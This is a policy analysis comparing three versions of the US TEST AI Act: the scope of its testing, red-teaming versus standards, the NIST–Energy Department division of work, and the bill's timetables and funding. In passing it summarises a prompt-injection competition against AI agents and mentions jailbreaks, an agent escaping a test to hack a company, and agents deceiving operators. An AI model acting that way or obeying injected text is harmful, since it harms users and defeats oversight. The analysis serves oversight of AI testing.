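The two versions differ mostly in emphasis, since the 2024 text also included provisions for standards, including standards for red-teaming. Its testbeds were meant to support building, attacking and repairing AI systems, whereas those in the 2025 text are meant to produce standards, and any attacks would serve that purpose.

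Red-teaming results are hard to compare, which is the best argument for starting with standards. As Encode points out, one company might give a varied group of experts full access and unlimited time, while another runs a single short round with a crowd of volunteers, and both can say they red-teamed their model. If neither exercise finds a serious flaw, an agency choosing between the two models cannot tell whether they are secure or the testers were weak, so it needs results from the same test.

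More ordinary kinds of testing also lack settled methods. Early in 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST has since been working on several parts of the problem. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) developed statistical models that give better estimates of the uncertainty in benchmark scores. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on another draft, about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the administration's current term for AI.)

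The international network's guidance covers only automated tests, mainly of what models can do, and leaves out red-teaming. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that the network's members agree that they need to test whole AI systems as well as models, but have not settled how to do it. Federal agencies mostly need tests of whole systems. In the document assistant example, much of the damage came from the assistant's access to the files, and a test of the model alone would have missed that. The standards the 2025 text calls for would therefore fill a gap, but they may take a long time to develop.

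Red-teaming can find dangerous flaws before anyone agrees on a standard. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million prompt injection attacks on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. More than 60,000 attacks, about 3 percent, made an agent break its rules. That rate is low, but an attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once. In the competition, an agent's resistance to attack had little connection to its size or capability, so agencies should not count on a more capable model to solve the problem.

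Many of the successful attacks also worked on other agents, and the researchers turned them into a benchmark for later systems. Red-teaming can therefore produce much of the material for a standard. CAISI, NIST's AI center, calls such competitions a "unique way" to assess how secure current systems are under attack in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

Uniform standards have drawbacks too. The international network warns that testers who automate their scoring may drift toward whatever a machine can score easily, even if it matters less. Agencies also use AI for very different jobs, which NIST seems to recognize. Its draft framework, released in August, helps organizations build their own evaluations in place of "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). A security standard would also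 need regular updates because attackers change their methods.

Taylor, who set up NIST's AI center and now runs an AI company, wants public, standardized tools for checking AI, including formal checks of its reasoning. His example is AI-produced mathematics that came with proofs others could verify. Proving that the assistant is secure would be much harder, because even a thousand failed attacks do not prove that it can't leak.

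For AI that agencies already use, it makes more sense to start with attacks than with standards. An agency that learns its assistant has exposed medical records has enough reason to act without knowing how other assistants compare. Standards matter more when agencies are choosing between products or checking whether a new version is safer, and it would be good to base the first ones on the attacks that keep succeeding. The 2025 text allows NIST to work in this order, but it would be better with the 2024 text's blue-teaming, so that agencies could get help fixing systems that fail a test.

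## Which AI systems and which dangers the testing would cover

All three versions of the TEST AI Act take their definition of artificial intelligence from the same 2020 law, and none excludes any type of AI, such as chatbots or image recognition. The sponsors narrowed the bill's scope by changing whose AI the testing was for and which dangers the testers had to look for.

### From misuse to the government's own systems

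The 2023 text is the broadest. It would require NIST to build testbeds for trustworthy AI in general, including some that examine "risks of misuse". A model can be misused even when it works properly, for example when it gives a terrorist accurate instructions.

The bill also covers commercial AI. Senator Luján's office promised in its one-page summary that the bill would make "commercial and federal AI systems" more reliable, and the bill would have given laboratory access to agencies that oversee commercial uses of AI. For instance, the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical devices that contain AI, could have used a National Laboratory's experts and computers to check one. This would have given regulators better tools without expanding their powers.

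The provisions on weapons of mass destruction do not directly order any agency to assess the risks of AI misuse. They are in the part of the text on the memorandum of understanding, the written agreement between the Commerce and Energy departments. That agreement would have to give NIST and other agencies enough access to the Department of Energy to set up a classified testbed "as necessary" and to assess the risks every year. A reluctant agency could have argued that it only had to be able to do this work. The text also names nobody to receive the assessments.

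Under the 2024 text, the pilot's "primary focus" is AI systems that federal agencies use or are evaluating for future use. The word "primary" leaves room for other systems, though the text does not indicate how much. Misuse, the yearly assessments and federal oversight of AI no longer appear in the version that the U.S. Senate printed in December 2024, which refers instead to "cyber, data, and network vulnerabilities" that could create substantial risks to critical infrastructure or national security if exploited.

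The 2024 text still includes the classified testbed "as necessary", but it now mentions weapons of mass destruction only as an example of what a vulnerability might lead to. A vulnerability is normally a flaw that lets an attacker do something to a system, such as steal its data. If a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb but a cleverly worded request gets around the refusal, testers could reasonably call that a vulnerability. The word fits less well if the model has no such safeguard and simply answers, although the danger is greater. The clearest weapons case under this text would be an agency's AI assistant leaking classified bomb designs.

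The sentence on the classified testbed is also ambiguous. The testbed would support the testing and development of "artificial intelligence systems to identify, evaluate, and mitigate" vulnerabilities. That could mean testing AI for its own weaknesses or building AI that finds weaknesses in other software. Only the second reading clearly covers a model's hacking ability.

In the bill that the U.S. Senate printed in May 2025, the pilot covers standards for evaluating AI systems "used by Federal agencies" or, in a later subsection, "to be used by Federal agencies". The bill does not mention weapons, misuse, critical infrastructure or a classified testbed. Its advisory working group has more freedom than NIST because the group's strategy can extend beyond agencies' systems. Capability is one of the eight properties the strategy must cover, so the group could propose a standard for measuring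 how much information about nerve agents a model can provide. But the testbeds would demonstrate standards only for agencies' systems, and the bill does not direct the group to consider weapons.

The sponsors' public language changed less than the bill did. In his office's 2025 announcement, Senator Durbin still said that the testbeds would help "protect against misuse". The announcement also listed protecting national security among the bill's aims, though the 2025 text could serve both aims only indirectly.

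### A narrow definition of national security

Only the 2024 text defines national security. It defines the term as "the protection of the United States from foreign aggression" and expressly excludes protecting the country's general welfare in any other way.

Almost the same words appear in the U.S. Senate's *Bicameral Congressional Trade Authority Act of 2019* (2019), a bill about tariffs. A 1962 law lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and President Trump used it in his first term to put 25 percent tariffs on foreign steel. The bill's supporters thought the government had stretched the term "national security" too far. Representative Beyer's office, summarizing a later version in *Congressional Trade Authority Act* (2025), complained that the Commerce Department had begun to count goods "beyond those necessary to satisfy national defense requirements". That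 bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Congressional Trade Authority Act* (2025), repeats the definition. Luján and Thune's drafters probably copied it from the 2019 bill or a similar one, although no drafting record confirms this.

The TEST AI Act gives no one any power over companies, so the definition would mostly have narrowed what NIST and the laboratories studied. It would have limited far less than the definition in a trade bill, which restricts a president's power to tax imports.

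If an American extremist used a chatbot to make a nerve agent and released it in a shopping mall, the attack would fall outside the definition because there was no foreign aggressor, even though a nerve agent is a weapon of mass destruction. The definition also excludes an AI agent that breaks out of a test and hacks a company on its own, large-scale fraud, and unfair decisions about who gets government benefits.

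The reference to critical infrastructure restores some of this coverage. The statute the bill relies on, as reproduced by GovInfo, defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. A vulnerability has to threaten only infrastructure or national security, not both, so the text would cover a flaw that let an American hacker shut down a regional power grid. It probably would not cover the nerve agent, which would kill people without disabling a vital system.

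The definition also applies to only part of the pilot. Testbeds for these serious vulnerabilities are one kind that the pilot must include. A separate provision lets NIST use the laboratories to make agencies' AI more reliable, with no national security condition, so NIST could still have checked whether an agency's benefits software worked. The testing would be most likely to leave out dangers that start inside the United States and involve AI that no agency uses.

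### Why the sponsors narrowed it

Luján and Thune narrowed the bill in their replacement text, which put the focus on federal agencies and added the new definition. The committee did not change either. There is no committee debate or written report to go on, so any account of the motives is an inference.

The 2024 text moved from misuse to vulnerabilities, probably because the sponsors wanted to keep Republican support. Senator Cruz accepted vulnerabilities as a risk worth acting on, but he dismissed the existential dangers of AI as "all theoretical" in his opening statement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*.

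Cruz also claimed several of the bills were meant to expand President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). A bill about the government's own software is much harder to criticize as industry regulation than one that mentions oversight of commercial AI.

Nextgov reported that one of Cruz's failed amendments would have limited another AI bill to high-impact uses, such as critical infrastructure and national security. The 2024 text has the same two categories, which is a further hint. But the match may be a coincidence, because both terms are common in legislation and Luján and Thune had written their replacement by the time Cruz spoke. His remarks are good evidence of what he wanted, but not that anyone negotiated with him over this bill.

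The executive order may also have made a broad bill seem less necessary. Encode noted in its analysis of the 2024 text that the order required companies to share the results of their red-teaming on dangers including biological weapons. The sponsors could have decided to leave commercial models to the order and use the bill for agencies' systems. If so, President Trump ended that plan when he revoked the order, and the 2025 text was even narrower.

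Industry may also have had some influence. Google backed the bill by the time of the committee's vote, according to FedScoop's *Senate Commerce Committee advances several bills on AI*. A focus on agencies' systems would suit a company that develops frontier models, the most capable AI models. But there is no sign that Google asked for the change, and it is unclear which version it supported.

The changes between 2024 and 2025 are harder to explain, because the sponsors were not preparing for a committee vote when they made them. The new purpose may have led to the changes. A program to develop open, widely shared standards is an awkward place for secret tests related to weapons, and the sponsors may have preferred to leave those to the Department of Energy.

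### Four test cases

All three texts would require NIST to set up a program without requiring it to test any particular model. The table uses specific cases to show which tests that program could include.

| Model to be tested | 2023 text | 2024 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model that no agency has bought or is considering | Permits the test | Permits it, outside the primary focus | Silent |
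| The same model while an agency is considering it | Permits the test | Permits it, within the primary focus | Probably permits it |
| A foreign open-weight model | Permits the test | Permits it; in the primary focus only if an agency uses or is considering it | Silent unless an agency uses it or plans to |
| A commercial model probed for nuclear-weapons knowledge | Permits the test and comes closest to requiring it | Permits it if the danger counts as a vulnerability, or outside the primary focus | Silent on weapons; possible as a capability test if an agency uses the model |

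The 2025 text would leave NIST's existing permission to build AI testbeds in place, so NIST could still study models the bill does not mention. But it would not be required to, and the pilot would not entitle it to the Department of Energy's help.

Every new frontier model starts in the first row, when outsiders know least about what it can do. A model that a company keeps for its own use may never leave that row. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House's voluntary framework offers another way to test some of these models, at least for their hacking abilities.

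The 2024 text clearly covers the model once an agency starts to consider it. The text sets no minimum for an "evaluation", so a short trial in one office might be enough. The 2025 text is less clear, because a system "to be used by" an agency could be one it has already chosen or one it might choose. The broader reading makes more sense because test results are most useful before the agency signs a contract, although neither text would require the agency to wait for them.

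The third row matters because Chinese models have spread so widely. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that result from training, so that anyone can download and run the models. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found Chinese open-weight models "already widely used across the American economy" and much of their use hard to track. The committee also warned that the models' behavior and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. That is a good reason for the government to study them closely, but the 2024 and 2025 texts don't focus on most of the businesses using them.

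A testing program based on what agencies use would tend to miss the foreign models that officials trust least, because agencies are less likely to adopt them. Such a model might still be covered if a contractor built it into a product sold to an agency, but the agency would have to know the model was there before it could ask for a test.

NIST has already tested Chinese models without the bill. In July 2026, its AI center and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while leading American models averaged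 76.2 percent. The result was useful to anyone worried about Chinese hacking tools, whether or not a federal agency planned to use the model.

The texts differ most over the nuclear test. Under the 2023 text, testers could question the model in a classified testbed and have weapons experts judge how much the answers would help a bomb maker, which is very close to the misuse the text describes. Under the 2024 text, they would first have to explain the vulnerability or treat the test as a secondary activity. Under the 2025 text, they would need an agency that used the model and a decision to count nuclear knowledge as a capability worth measuring. That text provides access to the department's facilities, but only for the pilot's activities.

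### No duties for developers

In all three versions of the bill, companies are only partners and advisers. The 2023 and 2024 texts would have NIST coordinate with them, and the 2025 text would allow them to sit on the working group and review test results. No version would penalize a developer for refusing to hand over a model or answer questions about it.

The Act's lack of power over developers matters most for leading closed models. NIST could often test a commercial model by paying for access like any other customer, but it would see only what customers see. To find out how much a model can reveal about nuclear weapons, testers may need a version without the usual refusals, and only the developer of a closed model can provide one. Open-weight models are easier to study in this respect because testers can run them on their own computers and try to remove the safeguards themselves.

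A bad result would not lead to any particular action either, because the bill sets no pass mark. If testers found that a new chatbot gave good advice on enriching uranium, they could warn the developer and tell other parts of the government, but the bill would not stop the developer from releasing it.

Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee when it approved the 2024 text, now wants much stronger requirements. Her proposal would have NIST set standards for frontier models and require continuous testing by the government and outside groups, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A committee aide said the penalties could be civil or criminal. But the proposal is a list of principles with no legislative text, and she will need other senators' support before those duties can become law.

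The aide also said that testing a model's ability to design nuclear or biological weapons might require "national security expertise", while outside testers could handle other questions, such as whether AI agents deceive their operators. The 2023 text was based on similar reasoning about weapons. The 2025 text still gives the Department of Energy a role, but does not assign it the job of evaluating these weapons risks, where its expertise is hardest to replace.

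### How much the narrow scope matters

The current bill covers dangerous capabilities poorly, meaning a model's ability to help someone cause great harm. A terrorist would choose whichever model was most helpful, whether or not a federal agency had a license for it. If the government mainly tests models that agencies use, it may learn about a danger only after the public has had the model for months. Even then, it may not be able to do much without any power over developers.

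In the bill's defense, the federal government is a large customer. If an agency refuses to buy a model until the developer fixes a flaw, the developer has a reason to fix it, and other customers who use the same model benefit too. This is an inference from how purchasing generally works, as the record on the bill contains no evidence of its effect on AI developers. But the developer could make the fix only in a government version, and a foreign company that gives its model away has little reason to care about federal contracts.

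Purchasing also addresses some dangers better than others. An agency that wants an assistant to search its files will care a great deal about whether the assistant leaks them. It has much less reason to care whether the model could teach someone to make nerve gas, because that ability would not make the assistant worse at its job, and a research agency might even prefer a model that knows more chemistry.

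Shared methods are a more convincing answer, because a test developed for one model can measure others. Encode expected the 2024 text to reduce misuse partly through better standards and security tools, even though the bill's pilot would focus on the government's own systems. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it produced in partnership with NIST's AI center. It is meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Testers could use a benchmark like this on a model that no agency has bought, if they had access to it.

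The 2025 text could lead to more tests of this kind, and developers might adopt them voluntarily to reassure customers. But the working group would choose what to measure first, and the text points it toward the AI that agencies use every day. The group could easily spend the pilot's first years on reliability and data leaks, which are real problems for agencies, and never test for dangers involving weapons.

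## How the bill divides the work between NIST and the Department of Energy

The sponsors have tried three ways to divide the work between the two agencies. In the 2023 text, NIST acts "in coordination with" the Secretary of Energy. In the 2024 text, the two act "jointly". The 2025 text puts NIST in charge, has the department coordinate with it, and adds a Working Group to advise them.

The bill does not define these phrases, and they have no settled meaning in government. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, notes in its guide to joint work between agencies, *Government Performance Management* (2023), that there are no commonly accepted definitions of "coordination", "cooperation" and similar terms. An agency that must act jointly with another needs the other's consent, while one that must coordinate probably doesn't, though it presumably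 has to do more than keep the other informed.

### Who would decide, supply and report

Under the 2023 text, the Director of NIST would establish the testbeds and so would have the final word on what to build. The Director would have to coordinate with a list of people, starting with the Secretary of Energy and then the head of a federal interagency committee on AI, who would choose which other agencies, companies and universities to involve. The Department of Energy would supply resources under a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department. The text does not require anyone to report to Congress.

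The U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act* (2024) would make the Director of NIST and the Secretary of Energy equal partners in nearly everything. They would jointly run the pilot, establish the testbeds, write the metrics, evaluate the results and report to Congress. The bill has no procedure for resolving disagreements between them. The Secretary of Energy outranks the Director, who runs one agency within the Commerce Department and is not in the Cabinet. A Director who disagreed with the Secretary would probably need the Secretary of Commerce to step in.

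Encode described the 2024 program as housed in the National Laboratories. Classified work would probably be done there, but the bill doesn't specify a location, and NIST could have hosted a testbed itself.

The 2025 text returns the program to the Director, who would carry out the pilot, hire any experts it needs and be solely responsible for reporting to Congress. But the Working Group would limit the Director's freedom, because the testbeds must follow a strategy that the group writes, and the Director has only one of its seats. That strategy would bind NIST even though the group's stated purpose is to give advice.

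| | 2023 text | 2024 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to build | NIST, coordinating with the department | NIST and the department together | NIST, following the Working Group's strategy |
| Who supplies laboratory staff and facilities | The department | The department | The department, to the extent its Secretary determines |
| Who settles disagreements | Not specified | Not specified | The Secretary of Energy on access; otherwise not specified |
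| Who reports to Congress | Nobody | Both, jointly | NIST |

### The memorandum of understanding

The two departments have signed agreements on AI without the Act. The Act would make a memorandum compulsory and set its minimum contents.

The first clause is nearly the same in all three texts. It requires the Secretaries of Commerce and Energy to sign a memorandum to implement coordination between NIST and the department. NIST's Director does not sign it, so NIST would depend on the Secretary of Commerce for good terms. Only the 2025 text sets a deadline, which is 180 days after enactment.

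The 2025 version of this clause contains a drafting mistake. It refers to the coordination "required by paragraph (2)", but the duty to coordinate is in subsection (a)(1), and paragraph (2) only lists what the memorandum must achieve. The reference was correct in the bill that the U.S. Senate printed in 2023, where paragraph (2) did contain that duty. The 2024 text had a different structure and cited the right subsection, so the drafters of the 2025 text seem to have gone back to the 2023 wording without updating the reference. They also restored access for "other Federal agencies"; the 2024 text had given access only to NIST. The mistake would probably do no harm, since the intended meaning is obvious, and a committee could correct it by changing a few words.

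The second clause, which matters most, requires in all three texts that the memorandum be "sufficient to ensure" NIST's access to the department's "resources, personnel, and facilities". This is stronger than a promise to cooperate, because a memorandum that left NIST without the access it needed would not comply with the law. Personnel may be harder to share than machines, because the department can add computers more easily than weapons experts. The memorandum would not have to give the department access to anything of NIST's.

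The 2023 and 2024 texts provide for access "as may be necessary" but do not specify who decides what is necessary. The 2025 text adds "and as determined by the Secretary of Energy". Under that wording, a memorandum that let NIST use a laboratory only with the Secretary's approval might satisfy the law.

There is a good case for the addition, because the Secretary is responsible for the security of weapons laboratories and for commitments to other users, and could hardly let another department's agency send people in at will. The Secretary would have had a great deal of control in practice under the earlier texts too, but NIST could have argued that a refusal broke the law. The 2025 wording leaves NIST little basis for that argument.

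The clause also limits what the access can be used for. The 2023 text has the longest list, which starts with advancing AI "tools, systems, facilities, capabilities, and workforce needs" and could have covered almost any project. The 2024 text lists testing agencies' AI, establishing testbeds for serious vulnerabilities, and developing standards and tools. The 2025 text allows access only to support the pilot.

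Only the 2025 text has a third clause, which would require the two secretaries to reassess the memorandum within two years of the pilot's establishment and every two years after that. The clause is headed "Renegotiations", but it would require them only to check that the memorandum still meets the agencies' needs. Under the 2024 text, the memorandum could have run without any review until the pilot ended.

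Regular reviews are useful because agencies can sign a memorandum and then neglect it. GAO's *Managing for Results* (2012) describes a memorandum on rural lending that the Small Business Administration and the Agriculture Department's rural development offices signed in 2000. The agencies did not appear to have put it into practice before it expired in 2003. GAO's later guide describes a better example, a 2021 memorandum between the State and Commerce departments on helping American businesses abroad. It recorded who would lead, what each department would contribute and how they would update the memorandum. The TEST AI Act does not require its memorandum to cover leadership, costs or disagreements, although the two secretaries could include them.

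### A dispute over supercomputer time

Suppose an agency plans to use a very large open-weight model, and NIST wants to measure how often the model leaks data. NIST asks for two weeks on a Department of Energy laboratory's supercomputer in March. The laboratory has already promised those weeks to a materials project under the Genesis Mission, the department's main AI initiative.

The example is invented, but a small testing pilot would face real competition for supercomputers. The Genesis Mission also relies on them and is meant to double the productivity of American research within a decade, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). It also has the backing of a presidential order, which the pilot would lack.

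The 2023 text requires the memorandum to ensure necessary access, but it does not settle whether that includes access to a particular supercomputer at a particular time. NIST could reasonably argue that it does, while the department could reasonably reply that a different machine or a later date would be enough. Because NIST would control the test but not the supercomputer, it would probably have to wait for access.

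Under the 2024 text, the pilot would belong to the department as well as NIST, so department officials would have approved the test and would share the blame if it failed. That gives them a reason to find the time. They would also have to measure their own cooperation, because the text ties the pilot's metrics to the memorandum's requirements, which include NIST's access. A refusal could count against the pilot in its yearly evaluation. But the department would help write both the metrics and the evaluation, and could press for lenient wording. NIST could not overrule the department if it refused to give up the two weeks.

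The clearest answer is in the bill that the U.S. Senate printed in 2025, under which the Secretary of Energy determines access. NIST could accept a later date, test a smaller model or rent commercial computers. It could also raise the problem at the secretaries' next reassessment of the memorandum, which might be two years away. Its strongest option would be the report to Congress, which NIST's Director writes alone and must use to identify any resources the program needs. The report would come too late for the test in March but might discourage the department from refusing access too often.

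The two agencies are unlikely to go to court, since both answer to the president. In any of the three cases, the dispute would go to the two secretaries and, if they could not agree, to the White House. Few officials would want to escalate a dispute over two weeks of computer time that far, so the Department of Energy would usually win.

The secretaries could avoid much of this by agreeing on terms before anyone needs the machine. For example, the memorandum could reserve 2 percent of one supercomputer's hours for the pilot, require three months' notice for large tests, and name an official to decide urgent requests within ten days. All three texts would allow such terms. GAO's guide recommends agreeing on a process for making decisions, and the bill would be stronger if it required one.

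### The Working Group

Only the 2025 text includes the Artificial Intelligence Testing Working Group. The Secretary of Commerce would set up the group, which would advise the Secretaries of Commerce and Energy. The sponsors want it to improve partnerships between government and industry, according to the Office of Senator Durbin (2025).

The group can have no more than ten members. The Secretary of Commerce, the Secretary of Energy and the Director of NIST, or their representatives, hold three of the seats and choose the other members from companies and universities. Outsiders could therefore hold up to seven of the ten seats.

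Two of the three officials come from the Commerce Department, because NIST is part of it. The bill does not provide for a vote, a chair, fixed terms or a way to adopt the strategy if members disagree. If the three officials chose the outside members by majority vote, the two from Commerce could outvote the one from the Department of Energy.

The bill does not reserve a seat in the group for the agencies whose AI the standards are for. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, would know far more than NIST about how an AI system behaves in a hospital. The word "include" before the list of members may leave room to add such an agency. Its staff could review test results without a seat, but the group also decides which applications the standards should cover first, and the agencies that use AI ought to have a say in that.

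Companies could also help write the tests for their own products. Their engineers often know the systems best, so excluding them would be a mistake. But a developer whose model is fast and leaks data would benefit from measuring speed first. The bill has no rule on conflicts of interest, but it requires the Commerce Department to publish the strategy online, where outsiders could spot a choice that favored one company.

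The bar on members from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran depends only on citizenship. It would exclude a Chinese citizen who has taught computer science in the United States for twenty years, and apparently an American who also holds Iranian citizenship, but not an American who works for a Chinese company. The bar applies only to members of the group, not to the experts NIST may hire for the testbeds or the people who review the results, though other security rules might keep them out of a laboratory.

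The group has to identify the standards it considers necessary, write a blueprint for developing them, and choose metrics for judging the pilot. In the 2024 text, the two agencies would have chosen the metrics for their own program. The later text has a modest advantage because a group with an outside majority might choose stricter metrics.

### How the timetables compare

Most of the deadlines in the 2025 text depend on the one before. The secretaries have 180 days from enactment to sign the memorandum. The Secretary of Commerce then has 90 days to set up the Working Group, which takes the schedule to day 270. The group has a year to write its strategy, which takes it to about day 635. The deadline for the testbeds is two years after enactment, or about day 730, regardless of when the earlier steps finish.

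The table shows the latest date for each step if everyone uses the full time allowed.

| Time after enactment | 2024 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Day 180 | No deadline for the memorandum | Secretaries sign the memorandum |
| Day 270 | No Working Group | Secretary of Commerce sets up the Working Group |
| Day 365 | Pilot starts | No deadline |
| About day 635 | No strategy required | Working Group finishes its strategy |
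| About day 730 | Agencies finish the metrics | NIST develops the testbeds |
| Four years | First evaluation goes to Congress, then one every year | Report due 180 days after the first demonstration and standards are complete |
| Seven years | Pilot and memorandum end | No end date |

If each step takes all the time allowed, NIST would have about 95 days to turn the strategy into testbeds. That might be enough time to adapt existing software to one new test, but it would not be enough to build a secure facility, or probably even to buy much equipment.

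Any delay at the start would shorten this period. If the secretaries signed the memorandum 60 days late and the later steps took their full time, NIST would have only 35 days. If they signed more than 95 days late, the strategy would be due after the testbeds that are supposed to follow it.

NIST could start preparing before it has the strategy, but it would risk building something the group did not want. The group could also finish early, and a short first strategy covering one or two properties might be better than a long one anyway. Congress could remove the problem with a simple amendment that sets the testbeds' deadline relative to the date the strategy is completed.

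The deadline for the report to Congress is much looser. It falls 180 days after NIST has completed both the first demonstration and the development of measurement standards. The bill sets no date for completing either, so Congress could wait years for the report if the program moves slowly.

The 2024 text sets deadlines for reports but not for the memorandum or the first testbed. Reports on foreign visitors to the laboratories were due quarterly, starting after 90 days, so Congress could have received about fifteen of them before its first report on the AI pilot.

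There is no penalty for missing any of these deadlines. An agency that misses one still has to do the work, and the main consequence is that members of Congress can complain. They would have more grounds for complaint in the first two years under the 2025 timetable, and more after that under the 2024 timetable.

### No authorized money

None of the three texts authorizes any money, so the agencies would have to pay for the work from their general budgets unless Congress provided funds separately.

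The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) includes the 2024 text of the TEST AI Act. The office found that the bill would not affect direct spending, which is spending that happens without a yearly decision by Congress. The pilot would need money from yearly appropriations, and the office listed that cost as "Not estimated". On the same list, it estimated that a bill on heat illness would cost $22 million over five years. That bill authorized $5 million a year, which gave the office a figure to start from, while the TEST AI Act provided no such figure.

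Without funding, NIST would have to find staff for a program it wants to lead, and the department would have to give up computer time and experts that its own programs could use. The bill does not specify whether NIST would pay for them, so general rules on payments between agencies would apply. This gives the laboratory another reason to favor the Genesis Mission in the dispute over the supercomputer.

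Congress has handled this better elsewhere. According to GAO, it required the Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs each to contribute at least $15 million a year to a fund for joint health care projects. Even a much smaller fund of this kind would give NIST something to offer the laboratories.

The Department of Energy's Hydrogen Fuel Initiative shows how much steady support matters. It worked well across several agencies for some years, and the research advanced quickly. But one official told GAO that the program faded when funding from Congress and support from the president declined.

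### One leader or two

The experts GAO interviewed for its 2012 study saw advantages in both single and shared leadership. A single leader can decide faster, and Congress knows whom to hold responsible. Shared leadership gives each agency a stake in the program, which helps when one of them has to contribute something valuable. The Department of Energy's laboratories are such a contribution, so the joint arrangement in the 2024 text was sensible.

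Shared leadership can fail when agencies do not work out their roles in advance. The Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Homeland Security shared responsibility for responding to a flu pandemic. In 2007, GAO recommended that they test this arrangement in exercises, but they had not done so when the H1N1 pandemic began in 2009. They then failed to coordinate the information they gave to state and local governments.

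A much more expensive failure involved a weather satellite program that the Commerce Department's weather agency, the Defense Department and NASA ran together, under a committee of senior officials from all three. According to GAO's *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2009), the Defense Department official who had the power to make purchasing decisions did not attend the committee's meetings and sometimes contradicted its decisions. People involved in the program told the auditors that reconciling the agencies' competing needs was extremely difficult.

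By 2010, the program's estimated cost had more than doubled to about $15 billion, and a demonstration satellite was more than five years late. GAO's *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2010) recounts that the White House then split the program into separate ones for the Commerce and Defense departments. According to SpaceNews, an independent panel had instead proposed giving the weather agency primary responsibility and having NASA handle the purchasing, an arrangement that had worked for years on civilian weather satellites. The bill's 2025 text resembles this model in putting one agency in charge and having another contribute technical resources.

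The comparison has limits. Faulty sensors caused much of the satellites' cost and delay, and three agencies were trying to meet different needs with the same hardware, whereas NIST and the department could run separate testbeds if they disagreed. GAO's examples show that shared leadership can go badly wrong, but they don't show how often it does, because auditors tend to look hardest at programs in trouble.

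Putting one body in charge of a joint project works only if that body controls the resources it needs. Congress created an office to be the single point of accountability for making the health records of the Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs work together. In 2014, GAO found that the office lacked effective control over its funding and staffing. GAO's *Electronic Health Records* (2018) concluded that the office still had not been able to play its intended role. NIST could face a similar problem under the 2025 text, because it would answer to Congress for a pilot that depends on the Department of Energy's facilities.

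More recent evidence also suggests that leadership and funding work best together. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026) draws on discussions with 14 former officials and specialists about goals that several agencies share. Some of them credited clear leadership and steady funding for progress in speeding up infrastructure permits. GAO did not independently check the views of this small group, but they fit the health records case well. The report also describes a 2024 law that requires at least two officials to jointly lead each shared goal, including one from the Executive Office of the President. That official is in a much better position to settle a dispute than anyone in the TEST AI Act's pilot would be.

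NIST is the better choice as sole leader for developing measurement standards. The work is close to its ordinary mission, and two agencies that had to agree on every definition might take years to finish one. Joint control makes more sense for classified weapons tests, where the Department of Energy would have to protect the information and supply most of the experts. The 2025 text drops those tests, so its choice of NIST as leader fits its narrower purpose.

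The bill's weakness is its access clause. The Secretary of Energy should be able to refuse a request that would endanger classified work, but the clause would also allow a refusal simply because another project was more popular. A fixed, funded allotment of computer and staff time would protect NIST from that kind of refusal without giving it control of the laboratories.

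## What NIST and the Department of Energy already do together without the Act

When the sponsors reintroduced the bill in May 2025, Senator Luján's office said it would "codify the ongoing collaboration between NIST and DOE to evaluate AI models". The two agencies already collaborate, mainly through a memorandum they signed in 2024 and a taskforce that NIST chairs. But this work is largely about whether advanced models could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, whereas the 2025 bill is about measuring the AI that federal agencies use.

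### From an executive order to a memorandum

President Biden's executive order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave both agencies instructions on testbeds. NIST had to develop testing environments for safe AI and help make them available, in coordination with the Secretary of Energy and the head of the National Science Foundation. The Department of Energy had to plan its own testbeds and build tools to check whether a model's answers could pose threats, including nuclear, chemical and biological ones. These tools also had to work for systems somewhat more capable than those of the time, presumably so they would not be outdated within months.

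Both agencies had 270 days, until July 26, 2024. On July 22, an under secretary at the Department of Energy signed a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains nuclear warheads, also signed it. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, signed last, on August 22.

The agreement, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Collaborations to Advance Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2024), mentions the executive order as background but takes its legal authority from older statutes, including section 22A of the NIST Act, which already permits NIST to build AI testbeds. The memorandum therefore did not lapse automatically when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

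Trump also told officials to end his predecessor's measures to regulate advanced AI (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The departments' agreement regulates nobody, so it was an unlikely target. Neither department seems to have announced that it was withdrawing, and the bill's sponsors still called the collaboration "ongoing" four months later.

### Who does what

The memorandum divides the work in more detail than any version of the TEST AI Act.

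| Work | Commerce Department, mostly through NIST | Department of Energy |
|---|---|---|
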